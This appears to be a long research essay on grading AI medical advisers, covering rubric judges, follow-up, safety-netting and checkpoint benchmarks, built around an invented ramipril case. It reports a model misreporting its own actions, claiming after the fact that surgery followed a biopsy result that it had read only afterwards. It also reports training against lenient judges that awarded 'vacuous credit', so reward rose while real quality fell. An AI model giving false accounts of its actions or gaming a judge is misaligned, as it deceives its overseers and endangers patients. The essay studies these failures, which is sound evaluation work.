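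A judge can also give credit for something the reply never did. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

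Fan and Yoon tested how common this was by taking 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion and having a stronger model delete whatever the criterion required. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and another, GPT-5.4-mini, in 69.8%. With judges like these, a vague line such as "keep in touch with your doctor" might well earn the three points for the blood test.

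### Two advisers with the same replies

Better rubrics and judges could correct all of these errors, so suppose the rubric is flawless and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose also the adviser comes from the GP's surgery, as in the earlier variant of the case, and can text patients and see laboratory results.

Advisers A and B give the patient identical replies on days 0, 16 and 30. On day 14, A looks for the blood result, finds none, and texts the patient to arrange the test, while B does nothing. The patient reads A's text, means to ring the surgery but forgets, and doesn't mention the text on day 16. The text does not appear in the chat because it went through the surgery's messaging system.

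Let hₜ be the chat history up to and including the patient's message on day t, let yₜ be the adviser's reply, and let s(hₜ, yₜ) be the score. Let τ be the whole trajectory, and let D(τ) equal 1 if the adviser chased the missing result by day 14 and 0 if it did not. A and B have the same three histories and the same three replies, so they have the same three scores:

s(h₀, y₀), s(h₁₆, y₁₆), s(h₃₀, y₃₀)

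But D(τ_A) = 1 and D(τ_B) = 0. Any calculation that uses only the three scores, such as their average or minimum, must give A and B the same result, so it can't show whether an adviser did its duty on day 14. Adding criteria doesn't help, because the verdict on a new criterion would also depend only on the history and the reply.

The patient's forgetfulness keeps the two cases identical, but in practice the comparison could be even less fair if A's patient did better. Suppose A's patient has the test on day 15, the surgery deals with a slightly raised result, and nothing else goes wrong. B's patient has no test until day 30, when the potassium is 6.1 mmol/L, and B handles the emergency perfectly. B then gets a high score for managing the emergency, while A gets no score for preventing one.

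If A's text were in the chat, the judge could read it on day 16, but under the usual instructions it would still grade only the last turn. The grading prompt in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits the score in this way. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *DistressBench*, a test of how models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. They reason that users experience the reply they receive, so a criterion met only in an abandoned earlier turn does not help them.

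That is sensible in a crisis conversation, where most multi-turn cases contain just three user messages. Over several weeks, the rule can penalise good care. If A had reminded the patient about the overdue test on day 14 and saw no need to repeat the reminder on day 16, it would lose as many points on a day 16 criterion about the test as an adviser that had forgotten it.

### Silence, borrowed histories and early grades

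Single-response grading misses A's work on day 14 because the patient writes nothing that day. In rubric-based training, the program samples replies to a prompt, which is normally a user's message. Without a message, there is no group of replies in which texting the patient could score higher than doing nothing, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to act that day.

A developer could write a prompt for the occasion, such as "It is day 14, a blood test was due, and there is no result." But a training set made up only of days when the adviser should act would teach the adviser to pester people. The set would also need days such as day 5, when the test isn't yet late and the adviser should leave the patient alone. Rein and colleagues give an empty reply a score of 0 because saying nothing is not a safe response to someone in crisis, but on day 5 the same rule would penalize the adviser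 for correctly staying silent.

*DRACO* (2026), a method for training software agents on long tasks, has a more suitable rule for days when no action is needed. A judge reads the whole record and marks each criterion +1, 0 or −1. A conditional criterion gets 0 if its condition never arose, so an adviser would score 0 on day 5 for "contacts the patient if the test is overdue". The rubric would still need a separate criterion to penalise an unnecessary message.

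Another source of error is a borrowed history, meaning earlier turns that the test's makers supply. If a day 16 test opens with another adviser's clear explanation of the blood test, the model being graded only has to follow up on that explanation, even if its own day 0 reply would have omitted the blood test.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in training. Developers often turn a long dialogue into a single-turn task by training only on the last reply and treating everything before it as fixed context. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model conducted, but when deployed it has to continue its own. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

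The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, performance rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer, though most replacements changed nothing.

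*TurnWise* (2026) reports that weaker earlier turns change models' scores but usually not their ranking. A borrowed history may therefore be good enough for deciding which of two models writes the better next reply.

These findings are harder to extend to advice. Li and colleagues used tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarising, and they kept the user's messages fixed, so they deliberately excluded any effect of the model's words on what the user did next. Influencing what the user does next is a large part of an adviser's job. If the day 0 reply had warned against ibuprofen, the patient might have bought paracetamol instead and never asked the day 16 question. Rein and colleagues partly address the problem by having the model under test write every adviser turn, but they also keep the user's messages fixed.

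A judge may also grade a promise before it is due. If the adviser writes on day 0, "I'll check for your result in two weeks", the judge can see the promise but not whether the adviser keeps it. *Autorubric* has a "cannot assess" verdict for criteria that a judge lacks the information to decide. The developer can then leave the criterion out, give it no credit or part credit, or count it as a failure. Suppose the last criterion in the ramipril rubric were "makes sure that the blood test happens", and the reply met all the others. Leaving it out would give 37 out of 37, while giving it no credit would give 37 out of 40. Either way, the developer is guessing what the adviser will do on day 14, and the grade stays the same whatever the adviser then does.

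*SkillRubric* (2026), a method for training agents that work with screenshots and software tools, scores each turn on both the agent's response and the observation that comes back, because the response alone often doesn't show what the action did. Waiting for that observation is easy because a software tool usually responds quickly. The result of an adviser's promise may come two weeks later, so the grader has to leave the criterion unscored until then.

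These three problems need different fixes. A simulated patient who responds to what the adviser actually said would fix the borrowed history, but if the patient always writes first, the test would still have no silent days. A test in which the patient sends nothing on day 14 could still use somebody else's advice from day 0. And a grader could examine every day of the adviser's own record but still mark the promise as kept on the day the adviser made it.

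### When a score for each moment would be enough

A defender of scoring one act at a time could accept all this and reply that the two-adviser argument works only because nobody graded day 14. Reinforcement learning has long dealt with sequences of decisions by assigning a value to each decision. Gao and colleagues apply this to conversation. They treat the transcript so far as the state, the reply as an action, and the score for the finished conversation as the reward. A reply's value, called its Q-value, is the average final reward if the model gives that reply and then continues as usual.

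The same idea works for a professional relationship if the state is the full dated record and the possible actions include sending a message, ordering a test and doing nothing. Suppose the aim is for someone to read a potassium result by day 21, and a competent GP will take over after the action being graded. If the adviser texts the patient on day 14, the chance of success is 70%. If the adviser stays silent, the GP sends the text on day 15 and the chance is 67%, so silence on day 14 lowers the chance by 3 percentage points. Each further day on which nobody acts lowers it a little more.

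Each score of this kind measures how much the action changed the patient's prospects, compared with what the GP would have done at the same moment. Luck between decisions helps or harms individual patients, but it averages out over many patients. An adviser's scores therefore add up, on average, to the difference in results between its care and the GP's care throughout. This is a standard identity in reinforcement learning, so the defender's reply is correct in principle. A grader who scores every decision moment this way could tell A from B without a separate score for the whole relationship.

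The reply holds only if the history contains every relevant fact, the grader scores moments when the adviser says nothing as well as its replies, and each score reflects the long-run consequences of the action.

Current rubrics meet the condition about facts only when the conversation contains everything relevant. Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each criterion on its own, without outside context. That works for one of their training examples, which asks for a dose of bicarbonate and gives the patient's blood chemistry needed to answer. On day 14 of the ramipril case, the relevant facts include the date, the prescription, the absence of a laboratory result and any texts already sent, but a chat transcript may contain only the prescription. This looks like the easiest gap to close, because x in the reward formula can be a dated record as well as a question.

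The rubric methods of Gunjal and colleagues and of Rein and colleagues begin with a user's message and omit the condition about silence. The formula would allow silence as one of the sampled actions, but developers would have to choose the silent days, write criteria that doing nothing can satisfy, and give the adviser a way to make contact.

A rubric's weights already partly reflect long-run consequences. A doctor who gives points for naming the blood test does so because of what might happen later if nobody does it, so the weight contains a rough forecast. But Rein and colleagues' clinicians set weights from 1 to 20 that rank priorities within one conversation and do not carry over to another, so adding a 3 from day 0 to a 15 from day 14 would be meaningless. The weights may also make little difference in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics,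 the trained model scored 38.8% on a held-out part of HealthBench, against 37.2% with the labels.

Gao and colleagues obtain better values by starting two conversations from the same point with different replies, running both to the end, and comparing the final scores. The difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies, though the estimate from a single pair can be far off. In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model in long dialogues with a simulated user. A program can easily return to any point in a text conversation and try another reply, but an adviser can't return a real patient to day 14.

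The method also needs a score for each finished conversation before it can value a single reply. A per-turn score that reflects long-run consequences therefore usually requires someone to examine longer records first, unless an expert estimates the consequences in advance and approves or rejects each action on that basis. The problem of dividing a final score among the actions that led to it is called credit assignment, and ordinary GRPO does little to solve it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr.Credit* that GRPO gives the same advantage to every step the model wrote in an attempt, useful or not. If GRPO were applied to whole trajectories, it would reinforce A's text on day 14 as strongly as every other message A sent.

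## What one response can show about follow-up

Longer records are expensive to produce and hard to score, so it makes sense to find out first how much of an adviser's follow-up a grader can judge from a single reply. On day 0 of the ramipril case, a grader can judge quite a lot, because everything the patient needs to know about the blood test fits in a few sentences, and the grader can check each one.

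### Safety-netting

GPs often see a patient before it's clear what is wrong, and they may wait to see how the symptoms develop. Safety-netting makes this wait safer. Roger Neighbour coined the term in 1987, according to *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of research in general practice. He wanted GPs making a preliminary diagnosis to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

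According to *Health care professionals' communication of safety-netting advice to patients with musculoskeletal conditions*, safety-netting advice tells the patient about uncertainty in the diagnosis, the likely course of the condition, and when or how to seek further care, including warning signs. On day 0, an adviser might say that nobody yet knows how the patient's kidneys will respond to ramipril, that the first blood test will show this in a week or two, and that the patient should ring the surgery the same day if vomiting or diarrhoea starts.

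Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, developed a way to record safety-netting advice in consultations. They count only conditional advice, of the form "if x happens then do y". They record planned follow-up, such as an appointment in two weeks' time, separately. They also exclude plans that depend on a test result, such as restarting vitamin D if the level is low. By these definitions, most of what the patient needs to hear about the blood test is not safety-netting advice. A rubric therefore needs separate criteria for the test and for the warning signs. Otherwise, a reply could earn its follow-up points with only a list of symptoms.

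Two coders independently applied the tool to 35 problems from 24 consultations. On average they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed 92% of the time on how soon the patient should act and 80% on whether the advice was generic ("Any problems, come back") or specific (naming a new symptom, such as coughing up blood, or giving a time limit). The coders were trained people rather than LLM judges, but their results show that one consultation contains enough information to grade safety-netting fairly consistently.

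GPs themselves would not always score well. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) found safety-netting advice in 60.4% of 96 recorded calls. Of the 93 pieces of advice, 60 contained something specific, and 60 did not say how soon the patient should act. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* reports full advice in 26 of 77 consultations, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. A rubric shouldn't require safety-netting advice in every reply, because some omissions are reasonable. In five of the telephone calls without it, the GP had arranged to see the patient that day.

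The telephone study also gives a good reason to grade the words themselves. GPs gave the advice in 53 consultations for which notes were available, but the notes mentioned it in only 34. Of 55 patients who had received advice and answered a questionnaire, 38 remembered it. Of 35 whose calls contained none, 13 said they had received some. A grader who relied on notes or patients' memories would often be wrong about what the doctor said, whereas a chatbot's reply is a complete record of what it told the patient.

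There is less evidence that safety-netting improves patients' health. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues noted a lack of research on its effects on safety, and thought that trials withholding it might be unethical because guidelines widely recommend it. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* reports that a lack of safety-netting has been implicated in harm to patients. A grader who rewards safety-netting relies mostly on professional consensus.

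### A vague criterion and a precise one

A developer writing one criterion about follow-up for day 0 might use the vague "advises follow-up", or could specify "tells the patient to have a blood test for potassium and kidney function one to two weeks after starting ramipril, explains that the drug can affect both, and says what to do if a result is abnormal". The table applies both criteria to invented replies.

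| What the reply says about follow-up | Vague | Precise | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See your doctor if you have any concerns." | Pass | Fail | Everything in the precise criterion |
| "Your doctor will want to monitor you on this medicine." | Pass | Fail | The test, the date, the reason and the action |
| "I'll check in with you next week." | Pass | Fail | The same four things, and perhaps any means of checking in |
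| "You need a blood test within two weeks." | Pass | Fail | What the test measures, the reason and the action |
| "Have your potassium and kidneys checked in three months, because ramipril can affect both. Ring the surgery if either is abnormal." | Pass | Fail | The date is far too late |
| "Have your potassium and kidneys checked in one to two weeks, because ramipril can affect both before you feel ill. If either is abnormal, ask the surgery that day whether to keep taking it." | Pass | Pass | Nothing |

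All six replies pass the vague criterion, so it would not affect which ones training reinforces. Only the best reply passes the precise criterion, so the fourth scores the same as the first even though it would probably get the patient tested. A developer could give partial credit by splitting the precise criterion into several. The test and its date should probably stay in one criterion, since a test with no date is easy to put off.

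Precise criteria take more work because someone has to look up the right test and interval for each case. They can also be too strict, as this one would be for a reply that used KDIGO's longer window. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses general criteria that apply to many cases, including three on follow-up, referral and preventive care. Its annotator guide matches the general criterion "recommends the appropriate tests and imaging" to a specific one naming sputum culture and urine antigen testing. General wording like this can work only if the judge knows which tests are appropriate.

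*ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns rubrics into program code, includes a sample that looks for terms such as "follow up" and "monitor" when it awards two points for follow-up guidance. The same code awards four points for medication safety if a reply contains at least 30% of eleven listed terms. "Consult your doctor or pharmacist about your dose" contains four of them, so it would earn all four points without mentioning any side effects.

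### Making a missing warning count

Even a precise criterion does little good if a reply can make up for failing it elsewhere. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, avoided this by grading each reply as a whole against a doctor's answer. They collected 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients' questions, and tested five models on 238 of them, containing 948 questions. GPT-4o judged each reply on a three-point scale:

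- A reply scores 1 only if its explanation, next steps and level of urgency match the doctor's, it includes any safety information or red flags the doctor gave, and it adds nothing false.
- A reply scores 0.5 if it is relevant but has one fault from a list, such as a missing red flag, a missing recommendation that would change what the patient does, or advice too generic to act on.
- A reply scores 0 if it misses the question, contains a harmful error, or is dangerously less urgent or more urgent than the doctor's answer.

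The judge's instructions add that "consult your doctor" does not satisfy a safety requirement. They also require the model to volunteer important information if the doctor volunteered it. That second rule would help on day 16, when the patient asks only about ibuprofen. If the reference answer included the overdue blood test, a reply that covered only ibuprofen could not get full marks.

GPT-5 did best, with full marks on 41.2% of questions, half marks on 47.5% and zero on 11.3%, though scores fell as the conversations went on. It's hard to tell how often the models left out a warning, because half marks cover several different faults, and the instructions give no score for a reply with two of them. The reference answers averaged only 62 words, so a model loses no marks for omitting a test that the doctor on Reddit also forgot. Munnangi and Savage recommend checking the judge's scores against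 structured ratings by doctors, but have not yet done so.

Under these rules, a day 0 reply that omitted the blood test would score at most 0.5 if the reference answer included the test, compared with 0.925 under the weighted rubric. But a model that sometimes leaves out something vital can still have a respectable average score over hundreds of replies.

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) suggest reporting such errors separately. Their rubric scores seven domains from 1 to 5 and adds a safety-critical flag. Before anyone reads the replies, the case writers list the hazard, the actions or omissions they consider unacceptable, any time limit, and the acceptable alternatives. An assessor raises the flag if a reply contains one of those errors, and records the words that triggered it. A high overall score can't cancel the flag. The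 absence of a flag means only that the assessor found none of the listed errors.

The case authors could easily agree that, on day 30, failing to send a weak patient with a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L to hospital that day should raise the flag. Day 0 is harder to settle. If the surgery put the adviser in charge of new medicines, leaving out the blood test is arguably a critical error. The omission is more excusable for a general chatbot, because the GP who prescribed the drug is responsible for monitoring. To write the list in advance, the authors have to decide what role the adviser has.

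Jiang and colleagues have not tested whether different assessors raise the same flags or whether the ratings predict anything useful in practice. They designed the proposal for evaluation, so a developer who wanted to train on it would have to turn the flag into a number. If the developer made the obvious choice and gave every flagged reply a reward of zero, a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a prompt where every reply in the group was flagged, because all the rewards would be the same.

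### Questions before advice

A follow-up plan also depends on what the adviser knows about the patient. The Specialist Pharmacy Service shortens the window for the ramipril test to seven days if the patient has diabetes, so an adviser that gives a date without asking about diabetes may give the wrong one.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied what models do before they have established the facts. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", and reveal the danger later. The patient who sent that message turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. Three models answered each case with and without a short instruction to ask about urgency first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to suitable care, and write a summary for the patient to read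 to a clinician.

In 9 of the 12 conversations without the instruction, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened with the instruction. The models wrote summaries for clinicians in 10 of the 12 conversations with the instruction and none of the 12 without it, although the researchers did not rate the summaries' quality. Even without the instruction, the models corrected dangerous plans in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient stated one. In the other, the model took "im foing to drink and sleep" to be about water and recommended small sips.

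The instruction was less successful at getting models to ask the right question. Without it, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting case, and only one did with it. Hua and colleagues also ran this case with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked. The patient revealed the diabetes before a scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

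All 12 first replies written under the instruction would have met a criterion such as "asks at least three questions relevant to urgency". Two of the three in the vomiting case would not have met "asks about long-term conditions and regular medicines". Both criteria apply to a single reply, so a grader using the second could have detected the omission without seeing the rest of the conversation.

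The study is small, with one run per case, model and condition, and the researchers reviewed the transcripts without independent blinding. They caution that giving advice before asking questions is not always unsafe, and they did not count emergency warnings as premature advice. A day 0 criterion could likewise allow the adviser to give urgent warning signs at once but require it to ask about kidney disease and diabetes before it settles on a date for the test.

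### Credit for a promise nobody can keep

All of these criteria depend on a judge that detects when something is missing, and the deletion test by Fan and Yoon showed that judges often fail to do so. As a control, Fan and Yoon also had a stronger model remove only generic statements from the same replies, leaving the required content in place. The two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of these cases, so replies lost credit only 11 to 25 percentage points more often when the required content was removed than when filler was removed.

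Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. They trained a model on HealthBench with each judge in turn, then had three stronger models grade the results on separate test cases. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the scores given by the stronger models fell.

"I'll check in with you next week" can easily earn vacuous credit. It specifies who will act and when, so it sounds more definite than "see your doctor", and from a practice nurse it would be a real arrangement. A judge that sees only the conversation can't tell whether the product has a calendar or any way to send a message. If the criterion is "arranges follow-up", the judge may well mark it as met even though nobody has arranged anything. The sentence is easy for the model to write, so training would tend to make it more common.

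Clearer wording helps. Fan and Yoon contrast "considers the patient's location", which a passing remark about regional differences can satisfy, with "asks for the patient's location". They also have the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, and use the lowest:

criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is whether the reply fulfils the requirement, coverage is whether the required information or action is present, and support is whether the reply and the permitted evidence back it up. A promise to check in might get 0.9 for both satisfaction and coverage. But if the judge knows that the product can't send messages, support and the criterion score should both be 0. A judge who doesn't know whether the product can send messages has to guess the support score.

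*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) instructs its judge that case information and the rubric "cannot substitute for content actually supplied by the response". This should discourage the judge from crediting a reply with a blood test that only the rubric mentions. A different safeguard is needed when a reply promises contact that the product cannot make, because the promise is in the reply and the judge has no information about what the product can do. A developer could give the judge a short description of the product's abilities and add a criterion such as "promises no contact that the product cannot make, and says who will check the result".

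Fan and Yoon's full method also revises the rubric and its weights during training. On the hardest HealthBench cases, a small model trained this way scored 13.02 for accuracy, compared with 10.56 for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

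### Stating a plan and carrying it out

If the surgery provides the adviser and the adviser can send texts, "I'll look for your result on day 14 and text you if it isn't there" deserves credit on day 0, but only as a good plan. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues test models that interview patients, they don't count a model's intention to ask something, written in its notes, as asking it. They also record separately whether the model made an essential request, whether it got the information, and whether the model or the test environment was responsible for any failure. The same records would suit the blood test, because an adviser can explain the test perfectly and the patient may still not have it.

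| A grader can decide from one reply | A grader needs a later record |
|---|---|
| Whether the adviser named the test, the date, the reason and the action | Whether the patient had the test and someone acted on the result |
| Whether the warning signs were specific and said where to get help and how soon | Whether the patient remembered them and sought help in time |
| Whether the adviser asked about diabetes, kidney disease and other medicines | Whether it changed the plan to fit the answers |
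| Whether it was honest about its ability to make contact | Whether it made contact when it said it would |
| Whether the urgency of its advice fitted the facts it had | Whether it revised the advice when new facts arrived |

The criteria on the left belong in a rubric for a single reply, and developers can use them now. They cover most of what a general chatbot that cannot contact the patient should do on day 0.

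## Revising advice when the facts change

On day 16 of the ramipril case, the patient asks only about ibuprofen, but the adviser should also update its advice about the blood test, which is now overdue and more urgent. A rubric for day 16 can check for this only if its author has worked out what an adviser should conclude from everything known by then.

Checkpoint grading applies this idea at several chosen points in one case. At each checkpoint, a grader asks for the adviser's judgement and marks it on the facts available by then. An adviser often cannot learn of an event on the day it happens. If a nurse takes the patient's blood on day 28 and the laboratory reports on day 30, a checkpoint on day 29 should show that a result is pending but not that the potassium is 6.1 mmol/L. An adviser that chose to wait on day 29 may have been right on the facts it had.

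### Forty hospital cases, stopped at 240 points

*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes WARD, a benchmark that grades models in this way on real hospital records. Clinicians picked 40 trajectories, covering 95 hospital stays, from one institution's records of 56,833 stays. Half follow a single admission, and half follow cancer patients, many of whom return for treatment several times. Each trajectory has 4 to 10 checkpoints, 240 in total, at turning points such as a new scan, a pathology report or a decision about discharge. At each checkpoint the model receives the full record up to that time and nothing later.

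The model then fills in a form with 19 fields, which makes 4,560 fields across the 240 checkpoints. They fall into seven domains:

- Evidence is the set of records that matter most for the current decision.
- Utilization links each of those records to the conclusions and actions it supports.
- Claims are statements that the record supports, contradicts or leaves open.
- Patient state covers diagnoses, active and resolved problems, and readiness for treatment.
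- Actions are the next steps.
- Safety covers mistakes and omissions that would make the plan dangerous.
- Stopping is a choice between further investigation, further treatment, waiting for a result, and discharge or follow-up. It includes a list of whatever still stands in the way.

WARD's list of outstanding matters is its closest match to the ramipril patient's overdue blood test. But WARD sets its checkpoints by events in the record rather than by the calendar, so it is less suited to testing what an adviser does on a day like day 14, when nothing arrives.

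GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, drafted the reference answers. A panel of 20 physicians reviewed every checkpoint, a second physician independently reviewed at least 40% of the checkpoints in each case, and a third settled disagreements. The review left the numbers of claims, state items and actions unchanged. The physicians may have reworded many items, but Ding and colleagues have no count of the changes, so it is hard to tell how far the answers still reflect GPT-4o's original selection of items.

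### From reading the evidence to acting on it

WARD scores most domains with F1, which falls both when a model leaves out items in the reference answer and when it adds items that are not there:

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + extra items + missed items)

Suppose the reference answer for day 16 of the ramipril case lists four actions. If an adviser lists six actions, three of which match, F1 is 6 / (6 + 3 + 1), or 60%.

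Ding and colleagues tested 15 models, 12 of which gave answers that the software could score. The median scores were 48.42% for evidence, 17.72% for patient state and 11.81% for actions. Kimi K3 had the best evidence score, 63.40%, but scored only 11.77% for actions. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best action score, 24.96%, but its evidence score of 45.34% was below the median. A grader who tested only whether a model found the relevant facts would have ranked Kimi K3 above GPT-5.6 Terra, even though GPT-5.6 Terra was better at choosing what to do.

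Five further measures compare a model's answers with its use of evidence, or with its answers at other checkpoints in the same case.

| Measure | What it counts | Results for the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Linked-evidence nonresponse | Where the model picked out evidence for a required conclusion or critical action, how often it still missed or contradicted that conclusion or action | 74.47–90.90% |
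| Later match | Where the model missed relevant evidence, how often it picked it out at a later checkpoint while it still mattered | Median 22.23% |
| Evidence regression | Where the model picked out evidence at one checkpoint, how often it failed to at the next, although it still mattered | Median 37.97% |
| Change response | Where the right stopping decision changed, how often the model gave the new decision before it changed again | 20.51–74.58% |
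| Stopping regression | Where the model's stopping decision was right and remained the right one, how often the model got it wrong at the next checkpoint | 0–39.18% |

An adviser would show linked-evidence nonresponse on day 16 if it listed the missing blood result as important evidence and then recommended only paracetamol.

At one checkpoint in a WARD case, Qwen3-14B judged the patient ready for discharge or follow-up and listed nothing outstanding, although the pathology report on the breast lesion had not come back. The reference answer was to wait. The model later reached the correct diagnosis of breast cancer, so a grader who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed the earlier mistake. In practice, that mistake could have sent a patient with untreated cancer home without a plan to read the report.

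The same model made the reverse mistake in a thyroid case. It correctly restated two reports on cell samples, but then gave "awaiting" those same reports as its reason to continue investigating, a plan that would have been appropriate before they arrived.

Qwen3-14B was the weakest of the 12 models and gave usable answers at only 83 of 240 checkpoints, so these two cases are not typical. But stronger models also had trouble knowing when to wait. At the 31 checkpoints where the right decision was to wait for a pending result, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 29.0% of the time, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The best list of outstanding matters, from Sol, scored only 22.89%.

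### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap between evidence and action scores comes from the scoring method. To get credit for evidence, a model chooses record numbers from a given list and labels their role. To get credit for an action, it must write a sentence that means the same as a reference answer it can't see. The LLM judge also gives no credit for a partial match. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference answer is to continue chemotherapy after checking the blood count, kidney function, liver function and symptoms. An answer that mentions only the blood count gets no credit and counts as both an extra item and a missed one.

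Doctors also score low under these rules. Three doctors filled in the same form at 50 of the checkpoints, and Ding and colleagues compared their average score with that of nine models.

| Domain | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 21.55% | 11.85% |
| Patient state | 28.15% | 14.70% |
| Actions | 35.01% | 15.79% |

This comparison is more informative than the raw scores because both groups were graded by the same strict matching. It suggests that the models do struggle with the task, but that a perfect score is not a sensible target, since the physicians' scores for actions ranged from 27.40% to 43.21%. The nine-model average also obscures how well the best models did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.93% for patient state over all 240 checkpoints, about what the physicians scored on their 50, although the two sets of checkpoints may differ in difficulty.

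The physicians' figures cover only single checkpoints, so there is no human figure to compare with the 37.97% for evidence regression. Experienced doctors, too, might vary from one day to the next in which records they list as most important.

The word "regression" can mislead here too, because each checkpoint is a separate request that includes none of the model's earlier answers. If the model picks out a scan at one checkpoint and omits it at the next, it has given inconsistent answers to a shorter and a longer version of the record, not forgotten the scan. Likewise, a match that appears only at a later checkpoint doesn't show the model correcting itself. A product that keeps a running list of problems and plans might do better than these figures suggest, or worse if an early mistake in the list carries over into later answers.

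Clinicians chose the cases because they were full of consequential decisions, and 35 of the 40 patients had cancer, so the percentages don't estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary care. The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4, which were among the leading models by October 2026. Those models may well score higher, and they could be tested with the same method.

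### When the model runs the case itself

In the checkpoint track, a model's bad decision has no effect on what it sees next. WARD's interactive track lets the model act, somewhat like the simulated visits other researchers use. The model uses software tools to read records, order tests, perform procedures and arrange discharge, and it sees the result of each call before choosing the next. Four models attempted ten of the cases, nine involving breast surgery and one thyroid surgery. They could take up to 40 actions in each case except one, which had a limit of 20.

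Of the 1,204 actions they took, 138 (11.46%) completed a step in the reference course of care. Another 27.66% attempted something before its prerequisites were complete. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end of the case, and raising the limit to 60 actions produced no more completions.

The other 88% of actions were not all mistakes. The software can release only results that exist in the original patient's record, and more than half of all actions were valid requests for which it had nothing to release. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed breast cancer and ordered tests for hormone receptors and other markers on the biopsy, but the order earned no progress. It then repeated the order word for word, which is harder to defend. Clinicians reviewed 168 actions that made no progress in five failed runs and judged 24 of them clinically reasonable. Technical faults also affected the completion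 figures. Repeated malformed tool calls ended nine of Gemini 3.6 Flash's ten runs, and connection failures cut short four of Kimi K3's.

Clinicians' ratings of the whole runs depend less on the reference course. Two senior clinicians, who didn't know which model they were judging, scored each run from 1 to 7, where 4 means adequate care with clear gaps. Sol averaged 4.4, and the other three models averaged between 2.3 and 3.1.

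A dated record of actions can show that a model's closing statement is false. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra performed definitive breast surgery before the biopsy result was available. It read the result afterwards, which confirmed cancer, and then stated that the operation had followed that confirmation. A judge who read only the closing statement would have found a correct diagnosis, suitable treatment and a sensible order of events.

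Terra had the highest checkpoint score for actions on the same ten cases, 26.18% against Sol's 22.41%, but Sol did better on every interactive measure in the main comparison. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a grader shouldn't assume that an adviser that names a good next step when asked will also take the steps in the right order.

### More conversation without better judgement

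Patients also reveal facts gradually within one conversation. In an emergency department, a triage nurse hears the main complaint, asks questions, takes measurements and decides how urgently the patient needs care. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on growing portions of such conversations, asking for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at five checkpoints. The first checkpoint covered only the four opening turns, which contain the main complaint, and the last covered the whole conversation. The main set was 425 simulated conversations based on real emergency records.

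They measured agreement with the correct level using a weighted kappa, in which large errors count more than small ones. For comparison, they also gave the models the completed written record of each case. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Completed record | Opening of conversation | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
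| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |

None of these models scored much better after the rest of the conversation. Scores for Qwen-3.5-27B and a smaller Qwen model fell by more than chance would readily explain, while the other four models' scores stayed roughly flat. The models did better on 50 conversations written by clinicians, scoring between 0.481 and 0.629 by the end, but again showed no clear gain after the opening.

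The later turns did contain useful information. In a further test on 50 of the simulated conversations, three emergency clinicians and the models could each choose at every checkpoint whether to decide or to hear more. The clinicians usually waited longer, and their agreement with the correct level ranged from 0.887 to 0.943. The best model reached 0.295. (The clinicians are also co-authors of the study.)

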